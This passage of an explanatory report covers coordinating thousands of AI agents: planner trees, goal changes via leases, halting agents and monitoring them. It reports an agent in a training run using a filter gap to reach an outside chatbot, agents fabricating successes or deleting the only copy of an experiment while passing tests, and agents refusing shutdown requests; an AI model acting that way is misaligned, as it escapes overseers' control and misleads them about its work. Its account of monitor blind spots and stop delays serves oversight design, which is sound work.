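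Chopra and colleagues didn't compare the protocol with a central planner, and a planner could use sensitivities too. In the GPU example, suppose each agent also reports how much its demand would fall if the price rose slightly. The planner can then calculate how far to move the price instead of using a fixed step. The price rises from 0.05 to 0.075, 0.094 and then 0.0996. After these three rounds, the agents ask for a total of 100.4 hours, with 100 available.

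## What happens as the number of agents grows

Task graphs, rewards and prices all require some communication between agents, even if it is only a bid. The amount depends on which agents can message each other. If 10,000 agents can all message one another, there are 49,995,000 possible pairs. An agent that received one 100-token message from each of the others would have to read about a million tokens before doing any work.

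A tree of sub-planners avoids this. If each planner directs ten agents, four levels of planners are enough for 10,000 workers. The tree has 1,111 planners and 11,110 channels, and no agent exchanges messages with more than 11 others.

However, an instruction from the top now passes through four handovers. If each handover preserves the intent with probability 0.98, all four preserve it with probability 0.98⁴, or 92%. At 0.90 this falls to 66%, and about 3,400 of the 10,000 workers pursue something the top planner didn't intend. A misunderstanding in the first handover misdirects 1,000 workers, compared with one worker in the last. Even at 0.98, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the top planner's ten handovers goes wrong.

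A flatter tree has fewer handovers. If each planner directs 100 agents, two levels are enough, and if each handover has a 90% chance of preserving the intent, both preserve it 81% of the time. But each planner must then read reports from 100 agents, and may write worse instructions as a result. Having every agent restate its goal before starting also helps. If this catches half the misunderstandings, the chance per handover rises from 90% to 95%, and four handovers preserve the intent 81% of the time.

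### 260 configurations on an equal budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of coordination in small teams by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a planner that hands out subtasks and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has a planner and some direct messages between workers.

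They ran these five architectures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, so they tested 260 combinations instead of 270. Every architecture had the same tools, prompts and compute, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a central planner |
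|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reasoning | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate on financial reasoning rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best on web browsing (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%.

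The financial tasks divide easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second goes through the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks, however, are sequences of dependent steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe to research and another the inventory to check. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

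Kim and colleagues find that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, and they consider this their most robust rule. Above that level, there are fewer failures left to fix, but coordination adds as much overhead as before. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

The statistical evidence for this rule is weaker than it seems. The rule depends on the regression coefficient for how a single agent's performance changes the benefit of adding agents. After corrections for testing many coefficients and for having only six benchmarks, that coefficient is no longer clearly significant, though the one for single-agent performance itself still is. A low single-agent score also doesn't guarantee that a team will help. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, and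 adding a planner still made results worse.

Kim and colleagues also measured how teams amplify errors, in two ways. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. If a single agent fails 50 tasks out of 100 and a team fails 60, the amplification is 1.2. They report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. Trace-level amplification is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work their coordination failures cause. This was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central planner.

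Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks on average, compared with 53.4% for a single agent and 53.7% for a centralised team, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. It is also odd that independent agents have the highest value, since the same paper gives them a coordination failure rate of zero because they never coordinate. Trace-level amplification on its own didn't help predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measures (p = 0.66).

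Error rates give more direct evidence that a planner catches mistakes. Agents overlooked something already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Hybrid teams failed at coordination most often, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% under a planner alone, probably because their protocol was more complicated.

The full regression accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among held-out configurations (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version, with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the coordination measurements add very little to the prediction of scores. The full version is more useful for choosing between architectures. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random guess.

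Giving every architecture the same compute makes the comparison fair, but it limits what we can learn about large populations, because the study is mainly about whether to split a small budget. A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent took 7.2, so 4,800 tokens spread evenly would give the team about 170 per turn and the single agent about 670. People usually run a swarm to use more compute than one agent can, as Google did with the 15,314 model calls behind its operating system.

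The teams were small too, with at most four agents in the main experiments. In a separate test of up to nine agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and centralised teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents. Extending the curve to 1,000 agents gives about 400,000 turns, or 400 per agent. But there is little reason for the turns per agent to rise like this in a tree where workers never talk to each other.

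All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the 45% rule holds, teams will help on fewer existing tasks as models improve. But people will also use better models to try harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time.

### Cursor's flat teams and hierarchies

Cursor tried much larger groups with a much larger budget, though without a controlled comparison. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the early attempts. At first, all the agents had equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file while using it so that no two agents would claim the same task.

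Agents held the lock on the shared file for too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so if each agent needs it for a third of its working time, the group can't do more than three agents' worth of work, whether it has 20 agents or 2,000.

Lin then let agents read the file freely, and had the system reject an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This method, called optimistic concurrency control, was simpler and more robust, but the agents became risk-averse. They made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult problems, so work continued for long periods without progress. Small changes are less likely to conflict with other agents' work, so each agent avoided conflicts for itself but held back the browser project.

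Separating the roles of planner, worker and judge solved most of these problems, and hundreds of workers could then change the same code with few conflicts. Lin also added an integrator to check and merge everyone's work, but it became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. An integrator that needed a minute for each change would get through 60 an hour, and the system later peaked at about 1,000 an hour.

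Lin describes thousands of agents working together in the final version, which used recursive planners. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents at a time, so the larger figure presumably counts every agent over a whole run. By then the limit was partly hardware, because each run used one large machine whose disk couldn't keep up when hundreds of agents compiled the code at once. A later run split the code into many self-contained packages, spent far less time waiting and had several times the throughput.

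Lin's policy of tolerating a small, steady rate of errors can work if agents repair faults quickly. Suppose 5% of 1,000 hourly changes break something, and each fault lasts half an hour on average. About 25 faults are then open at any time, however long the system runs. The agents also had the code working again within a few days after the split into packages left it badly broken.

The agents wrote the browser in close to a week, producing over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Cursor says they used trillions of tokens, or very roughly a million per line. In another experiment, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own product to a different interface framework, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the early automated checks but still needed careful review. The code Lin expected to reach customers soon was a program that made video rendering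 25 times faster, which Lin credits to "a long-running agent", not a swarm.

Programmers were sceptical of the browser at first because its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post named after Lin's, that he built it once Cursor had added instructions. It displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. Willison found the result very impressive, and took the obvious glitches as evidence that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

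*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) called the browser buggy and incomplete, and reported that Cursor's chief executive had said only that it "kind of works". A Cursor engineer told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it. Lin attributes much of this to the instructions. For example, the agents needed explicit performance requirements before they focused enough on speed, and the first version had a design that could never have grown into a full browser.

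It is hard to say how much the hundreds of agents contributed. Lin used them because one agent would have been far too slow, and wanted to know whether ten times the compute could produce ten times the meaningful output. Lin reports that the number of tokens processed grew in proportion to the number of agents, but token counts don't measure how much each extra agent improved the browser. Cursor also never gave one agent the same number of tokens and a year to use them.

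### The planner as the bottleneck

Adding workers doesn't help if the planner fails. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four systems for online research, coding, web browsing and answering questions from stored information. Each had GPT-4o as its planner and two to four workers running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When a system failed a task, people labelled the failure as the planner's, such as a bad plan or the wrong choice of worker, or as a worker's error in using its tools. Workers caused only 32.4% of the failures, ranging from 21.0% in the question-answering system to 36.2% in the web-browsing system.

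Some failures labeled as the planner's are partly due to a worker's mistake. A planner often notices the mistake and rearranges the plan, but then loses track of where it was and repeats itself or stops early. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the planner's apparent share of the failures.

They also measured how uncertain a planner was about which of seven workers to call next. Their measure is the entropy

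H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of calling worker i. It is zero when the planner is certain and about 2.8 bits when all seven workers are equally likely. They modelled its change over time t as

H(t) = A·e^(−γt)·sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term is an oscillation that fades as the planner settles on an approach. The second grows as the planner's context fills with reports. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the workers' outputs with clean, correct evidence, the size of the oscillation, A, fell by more than four-fifths, so much of the planner's difficulty seems to have come from what the workers sent it. But the equation has six adjustable parameters and the main fits covered only six steps, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact values.

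Longer reasoning didn't improve GPT-5's planning. It got 25.1% of its planning steps right at a high reasoning setting and 30.2% at a low one, which used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues think a planner's own reasoning crowds out its instructions and the workers' reports. If they are right, planning should get worse as a planner directs more workers, since more reports must share the same space.

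Kim and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. For all three companies' models, teams with a weak planner and strong workers did better at web browsing than teams with a strong planner and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, a weak planner with strong workers scored 42%, while strong models in both roles scored 32%.

Both findings could be right, because counting failures shows where a run went wrong and swapping models shows where extra ability helps. Stronger workers also send the planner cleaner evidence. The planner in Zhu and colleagues' study was also GPT-4o, which is a poor guide to planners in late 2026, but it was already the weak point with four or fewer workers. Sub-planners can take over some of the root planner's reading, but the root planner still has to divide the objective correctly.

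### Single agents against populations

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt given to one agent. On average, a result used as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

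*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that this costs $100 to $1,000. It reports that, by OpenAI's count, 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. The fully solved problems include Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. By comparison, the 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes problem cost millions of dollars in compute, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

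These results make it harder to argue that difficult problems need a population of agents. They don't show that a single agent could have solved Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison on the same problem. One of the most important October results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute.

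The price per result also leaves out the failures. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and succeeded on about 9% of them. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That total may not be far from the cost of the Navier–Stokes run. For a similar amount of money, OpenAI could concentrate thousands of agents on one famous problem or spread single agents over thousands of problems.

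In a sense, the 4,000 attempts were a population of agents with a list of problems in place of a planner. They resemble the independent teams that did so badly in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but those teams had to merge several answers to one question without checking them. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject a wrong answer, and failing on one problem doesn't harm the others.

More attempts at each problem would have helped OpenAI only if the model can sometimes solve a problem it failed the first time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a reliable checker identifies correct answers, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.093 and ten attempts, that is 62%. But 9.3% is an average over problems. If the model could always solve 372 of them and never solve the rest, ten attempts at each would cost ten times as much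 and solve nothing new. The actual gain is probably between these two extremes, and a planner can estimate it by repeating a small sample of the failures.

Coordination is more useful than repetition when one agent's partial result helps another. If one agent proves a lemma, the others can use it without proving it again, and if it reports a dead end, they can avoid exploring it. These gains have to exceed the overhead of communication. The Minecraft teams lost so much because their agents had almost nothing useful to tell each other.

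Speed is a separate reason to use more agents. Suppose the bicycle company wants prices from 40 competitors, and an agent needs an hour and $1 of compute for each competitor. A single agent would finish in 40 hours for $40. Ten workers and a planner might finish in five hours for $60, so the company would pay an extra $20 to have the prices 35 hours sooner.

Before doing so, the company could give a single agent five of the competitors. If the agent gets four of the five right, more workers will mainly save time. If it gets only two right, the company needs to know why. If the agent failed because its memory filled up, splitting the work among several agents may help, since each would have less to read. If the competitors don't publish their prices, ten workers won't find them either.

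## Changing goals while agents are working

If the trial with five competitors shows that most of them hide their prices, the planner has to change its plan, perhaps by asking for quotes instead. By then, other agents may already be working on the old plan. The people in charge also change their minds. At Cursor, Lin rewrote the browser project's initial instructions while it was running, because the agents' output showed where the instructions were vague.

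A failed task may also need a new plan, or only another try. If a type of task normally succeeds 80% of the time, three failures in a row would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time, so the planner should probably rewrite the task before trying again. But among 1,000 such tasks, about eight would fail three times by chance.

An agent that finishes its task is free to take another. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to running several copies of its programming agent together, describes a shared list that marks each task as pending, in progress or completed. The software blocks a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and then the next free agent can claim it.

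Changing a goal can make half-done work useless. If the planner revises the database design every two hours, and each revision makes a worker restart a three-hour task, the worker never finishes.

### How a new goal reaches the workers

The simplest method is *polling*, where each worker regularly checks whether its goal has changed. A worker that checks every ten minutes will spend an average of five minutes working towards an old goal after each change. Checking more often shortens this delay but uses more model calls, and the goal usually hasn't changed. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a summary of talks by people who run large numbers of agents, reports that the software company Intercom found about 60% of its token spending went on checking proposed code changes. Two of the speakers had replaced this kind of repeated checking with ordinary programs that wait for an event, such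 as a failed test, before waking the agent.

The planner can also *push* the change to the workers as a message. In Anthropic's agent teams, the sender writes the message to a file that serves as the recipient's mailbox, and gets an error if the write fails. A successful write doesn't guarantee that the recipient will read the message soon or act on it. An agent in the middle of a long model call can't read new messages until the call ends or somebody interrupts it.

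To pass on a changed goal, the planner also has to know which agents to tell. In Cursor's final design, the root planner isn't given information about whether its tasks have been picked up or by which agents, so it can't easily recall a task. Workers can reach the planner more easily, because a finished worker's note can restart it even if it had considered its work done.

A third method is to let the goal expire. A *lease* gives a worker a task for a limited time, after which the worker must renew it or stop. The computer scientists Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 to keep copies of files up to date across a network. Leases also help when workers crash. The locks in Cursor's early system had no time limit, and Lin found that agents could fail while holding one. With a lease, the task would have become available again when the time ran out, without anyone noticing the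 failure.

### When half the workers have the old goal

Suppose 200 workers are collecting purchase prices for cargo bicycles. Each has a batch of 40 shops and checks ten an hour, at a cost of $1 per shop. Two sub-planners direct 100 workers each. At noon, the company decides to lease its bicycles instead of selling them, so the planner changes the goal to collecting monthly lease prices. One sub-planner passes on the change immediately. The other is overloaded and leaves the change out of its instructions, so half the workers still have the old goal.

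Without leases, these 100 workers finish their batches. If they are halfway through on average, they collect another 2,000 purchase prices, which costs $2,000.

Now suppose a simple program bypasses the sub-planners, grants leases directly to the workers, and gives them the current goal at every renewal. If leases last 30 minutes, a worker has 15 minutes left on average when the goal changes. The 100 workers together collect about 250 more purchase prices after the change, and none of them continues with the old goal for more than half an hour.

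Shorter leases waste less work but need more renewals. If each renewal takes one model call at six cents and the goal changes once every four hours, the costs over those four hours are:

| Lease | Work on the old goal | Renewals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 1 hour | $500 | $48 | $548 |
| 30 minutes | $250 | $96 | $346 |
| 5 minutes | $42 | $576 | $618 |

The total cost here is lowest, at $310, when leases last about 19 minutes. If an ordinary program can renew leases without a model call, renewals cost almost nothing and leases can be much shorter.

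Mixing results collected under the old and new goals may be a bigger problem than the wasted money. If 250 purchase prices averaging $4,000 end up in a table with 1,000 monthly lease prices averaging $90, the average in the table rises to $872. Someone would probably notice that, but if the planner had changed the goal from prices with sales tax to prices without it, the mixture could easily go unnoticed.

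Version numbers keep results for an old goal from being mixed with results for the current one. The planner numbers each version of a goal, and workers attach that number to their results. Once version 8 is in force, the system can reject results for version 7 or store them separately. This also catches late results from a worker whose lease expired during a long model call and whose task another worker has taken over.

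Cursor checked that nobody had changed a file since an agent last read it. That check wouldn't be enough when goals change, because a worker can read the latest version of a file and then make a change that serves the old goal. The file and the goal therefore each need a version number.

A worker that has received the new goal may still not follow it well, because its context is full of the old goal and its reasoning about that goal. The planner can replace the worker with a fresh agent that has seen only the new goal. Lin's agents needed periodic fresh starts to prevent drift and tunnel vision, even when the goal hadn't changed. Lin also had them regularly rewrite their notes instead of adding to the end, so that old plans didn't pile up.

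A fresh agent lacks what its predecessor learned. In Intent, an open-source system for directing many agents, the old agent briefs its successor before it retires, according to Wroblewski. Clement Pang, who has spent six months building Intent, recommends keeping the specification outside the agents' contexts, in a place where they can all read and edit it. That makes updates easy, but it also means one worker's mistake can redirect everyone. It may be safer to let workers propose changes and have only the planner make them.

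### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is the largest known case of people changing agents' goals during the work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time.

OpenAI started the run on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. It gave all the open ones and a few other problems to groups of agents. Agents could send messages only within their own group.

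The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and solving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B ask for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and C and D ask for an example in which it breaks down. OpenAI suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so different groups were trying to establish opposite answers. This makes sense when nobody knows the answer, because a single group told to prove smoothness might never look seriously for a counterexample. (Strictly speaking, both sides could have succeeded, because A and B exclude outside forces on the fluid, while C and D allow them.)

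Some groups worked on problems that OpenAI considered easier, such as the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on that problem for about 50 hours and showed that a singularity can form even without an outside force.

This led OpenAI's staff to think Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler result in the agents' prompts. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model, which was still in training.

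At first, the staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to condense the most useful findings from each group, and put these into new prompts. The group that solved the problem had received one of these prompts. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts described the staff's role as "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups".

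The timing of this exchange matters. If ten groups try ten different approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If the groups share their findings on the first day and all adopt the same approach, the chance falls to 10%, unless pooling their efforts makes that approach much more likely to work. If they never share anything, a group may fail because it lacks a lemma that another group has already proved.

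The agents found the solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first ones started. They proved versions C and D using a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Euler result took about 50 hours, so the solution came at most about 38 hours after it.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so on average the agents wrote far more for themselves than for each other. The whole effort, including the other problems, used about 300 billion tokens.

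People made most of the decisions about goals:

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Which problems to try, and which version each group got | People |
| Moving agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result | People |
| Giving agents the Euler result and a newer model | People |
| When to share findings between groups | People |
| What to include in the condensed findings | Codex, with an unknown amount of human selection |
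| Which mathematical ideas to develop, and what to tell others in the group | Agents |

The agents also started from earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built singular solutions by combining infinitely many smooth layers, but the outside force in their examples wasn't smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says it accessed none of their specific user data but can't rule out that de-identified data helped improve its models.

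In its announcement, OpenAI didn't disclose the prompts, the number of groups, or how often it shared findings between them. It also didn't say whether the agents it moved kept their old contexts or started fresh. Most importantly, it didn't explain whether one of the 10,000 "coordinating agents" set goals for the rest, whether the agents formed a tree, or whether each chose its own work. The run is therefore good evidence that people can redirect a very large population within days, but much weaker evidence that an AI planner can.

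We also can't tell which change helped most. Within four days, the agents working on Navier–Stokes were joined by more agents and received a better model, the Euler result and other groups' findings. OpenAI reported no comparison group without these changes.

### Stopping one agent, a branch or everything

Once one group had solved the problem, the others had no reason to keep working on it. Stopping is the extreme case of changing a goal, because the agent gets no new one.

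To stop a single agent, the planner can ask it to shut down or cut it off. Anthropic's agent teams offer both options. The lead agent can ask a teammate to shut down, and the teammate can agree, or refuse and explain why. Refusing is useful if, for example, the teammate is halfway through updating a database. But a confused or misbehaving agent may refuse for bad reasons, so the user can also stop a teammate directly by pressing a key.

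Stopping a branch takes more care. If the planner halts ten workers but not their sub-planner, the sub-planner may treat them as crashed and start ten more, much as the Sentinel in Google's operating system run replaced agents that had stopped making progress. The planner should first block new agents in the branch, then halt the sub-planner, and then the workers. It could do this by giving every agent in the branch the same label and having the computers that run the model reject any request with that label.

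A halt order that travels as a message is slower and less reliable. If it passes through four levels of planners that each check their messages every two minutes, it takes about four minutes on average to reach the workers. One planner that has stopped reading messages can block the order for every agent below it.

A central control over the model itself avoids the chain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system tracks all the work models do in the company's research, including training and testing.

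*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes how a job is stopped. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because this software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them afresh each time. In effect, every job has a very short lease. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

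If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. An attacker therefore can't keep a job running by disabling it. But a fault in Control Room can stop all the research jobs it covers at once, even when nothing is wrong with the jobs themselves.

The 35 seconds count only from the order to stop, which may come much later than the first sign of trouble. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after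 the alert. If they had taken just as long to give the order, a 35-second stop would have saved almost no time.

OpenAI's monitoring models can now pause a job without waiting for a person if the risk seems high enough. A training job should also stop automatically if the monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*.

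Stopping all the agents centrally also requires control over every computer that runs them. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch is enough for large models, which may run in data centres around the world, including some outside the company's control. The same problem would affect a planner that directs agents from several companies, as Moonshot AI's Claw Groups feature allows. No company could halt the whole population, because each could cut off only its own model.

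### Half-finished actions

Refusing an agent's next request for model output doesn't by itself stop a program that the agent has already started. If a worker in the database migration starts a script that copies a million orders, the script may keep running after the worker has stopped. To stop the script, the system has to shut down the machine it runs on or revoke the script's access to the database.

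A halt during the copying would do little harm, because the shop still uses the old database and another worker can delete the partial copy and start again. A halt during the switch-over could be much worse, because customers can't buy anything if the worker has closed the old database to new orders but hasn't yet connected the shop to the new one. A lease could help here too, by reopening the old database automatically after two minutes unless the worker confirms that the switch has succeeded.

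Actions outside the company's systems are harder to reverse. Suppose the system halts an agent after it orders 50 bicycle frames from a supplier but before it records the order. The replacement agent finds no record and orders another 50. If the supplier's system rejects a second order with the same number, the planner can prevent this by giving the order a unique number before any agent sends it. Email has no such protection, so a replacement that can't tell whether its predecessor sent a message should check the outbox before sending it.

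## Monitoring thousands of agents

A monitor has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can halt or redirect an agent. It needs to check whether the work is progressing, whether it is correct and whether it is permitted, because work can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, one worker may collect accurate prices ahead of schedule by logging in to a competitor's site under a false name, while another may follow every rule but make no progress because it spends all day on a site that never loads.

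| Evidence | Most useful for checking | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Status reports | Progress | Anything the agent hasn't noticed or leaves out |
| Test results | Correctness | Anything the tests don't cover, including how the agent got the result |
| Action logs | Permission | Whether a permitted action was sensible |
| Messages | Progress and permission | Work that agents don't discuss |
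| Resource use | Progress | What the agent is using the resources for |

Comparing two kinds of evidence can take less work than reading either closely. If a worker reports checking 40 shops but its action log lists visits to only 25 websites, an ordinary program can detect the mismatch.

### Why an agent's own report is the weakest evidence

Agents report on their own work, so their reports leave out any mistakes they didn't notice. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by single agents in software, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Some agents made up a successful result. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

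Test results are better evidence, as long as the agent can't change the tests. But one agent in the study ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still passed its test, and somebody would have had to check the action log to find the deletion.

A solution can also reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), people checked each step of three frontier models' solutions to difficult physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. Such errors may not matter to someone who only wants the answer, but they do matter if other agents build on the steps.

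### More messages than anyone can read

The agents in OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes run sent 2.7 million messages, or about 30,700 an hour. A person who takes ten seconds per message can read 360 an hour, so keeping up with them all would take about 85 people reading at any time, or roughly 256 people working eight-hour shifts.

The messages were only part of the run's 130 billion output tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, so reading all the output during the run would take about 74,000 people reading at any given time.

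The simplest response is to read a random sample. If a fraction f of the messages is faulty, the chance that a sample of n messages contains at least one faulty message is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Reading 1% of the 2.7 million messages would take one person 75 hours, with these results:

| Faulty messages in the run | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
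| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well for measuring common faults, such as workers misreading their instructions, but it will probably miss a single catastrophic one. The reviewer also has to recognise the fault, and if that requires reading two messages together, a 1% sample of messages has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both.

A monitor is more likely to catch faults if it reads more of the messages that are likely to contain them. OpenAI, for example, looks for conversations with its models in which the user's mood gets worse, because these are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. For agents, the monitor might read every message about deleting data or spending money and sample the rest.

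### Screening and false alarms

A model can read every message, but it raises false alarms. Suppose 270 of the 2.7 million messages are faulty, and the screening model flags 90% of the faulty messages and 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 243 faulty messages and about 27,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 26 reviewers on duty at all times. After 100 false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer may well dismiss a real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the model would have to flag no more than about one harmless message in 11,000.

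If a second screening model also passes on 90% of the real faults and 1% of the false alarms, people receive 489 alarms, of which 219 are real, and can review them in about 41 hours. This estimate holds only if the two models make independent mistakes, so the second shouldn't be a copy of the first.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that run on the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Next come a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond. Such a system can check everything with a method that takes little compute and save the more intensive checks for suspicious cases.

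Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that an earlier version of the monitor analysed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs raised a moderate alert, many of them because of deliberate tests, and none raised the most serious kind. People can easily review that many alerts, which amount to at most one in 10,000 runs. But a monitor that misses most problems would also raise few alerts, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI couldn't yet confidently measure how many problems its monitor missed in ordinary use.

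One way to estimate how many faults a monitor misses is to plant some. If staff plant 20 faults and the monitor finds 8, it has caught 40% of them. If it also finds 12 real faults, there were probably about 30 real faults in total. The estimate is only good if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the real ones look like.

Screening may also come too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent can keep working during the review. The monitor can stop the conversation, but by then the agent may already have deleted something. The guide therefore recommends that a person approve consequential actions beforehand. It also warns that a flag means somebody should look at the agent's actions, and doesn't prove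 that the agent disobeyed.

### Summaries and exceptions

In a tree of planners, each sub-planner can summarise the work below it, but reports lose detail on the way up just as instructions do on the way down. If three sub-planners in a row each keep an unusual detail 80% of the time, it reaches the top planner 51% of the time. A sub-planner also reports on work it directed, so its summary has the same weakness as a worker's report on its own work. The top planner can guard against this by reading a few raw logs from every branch.

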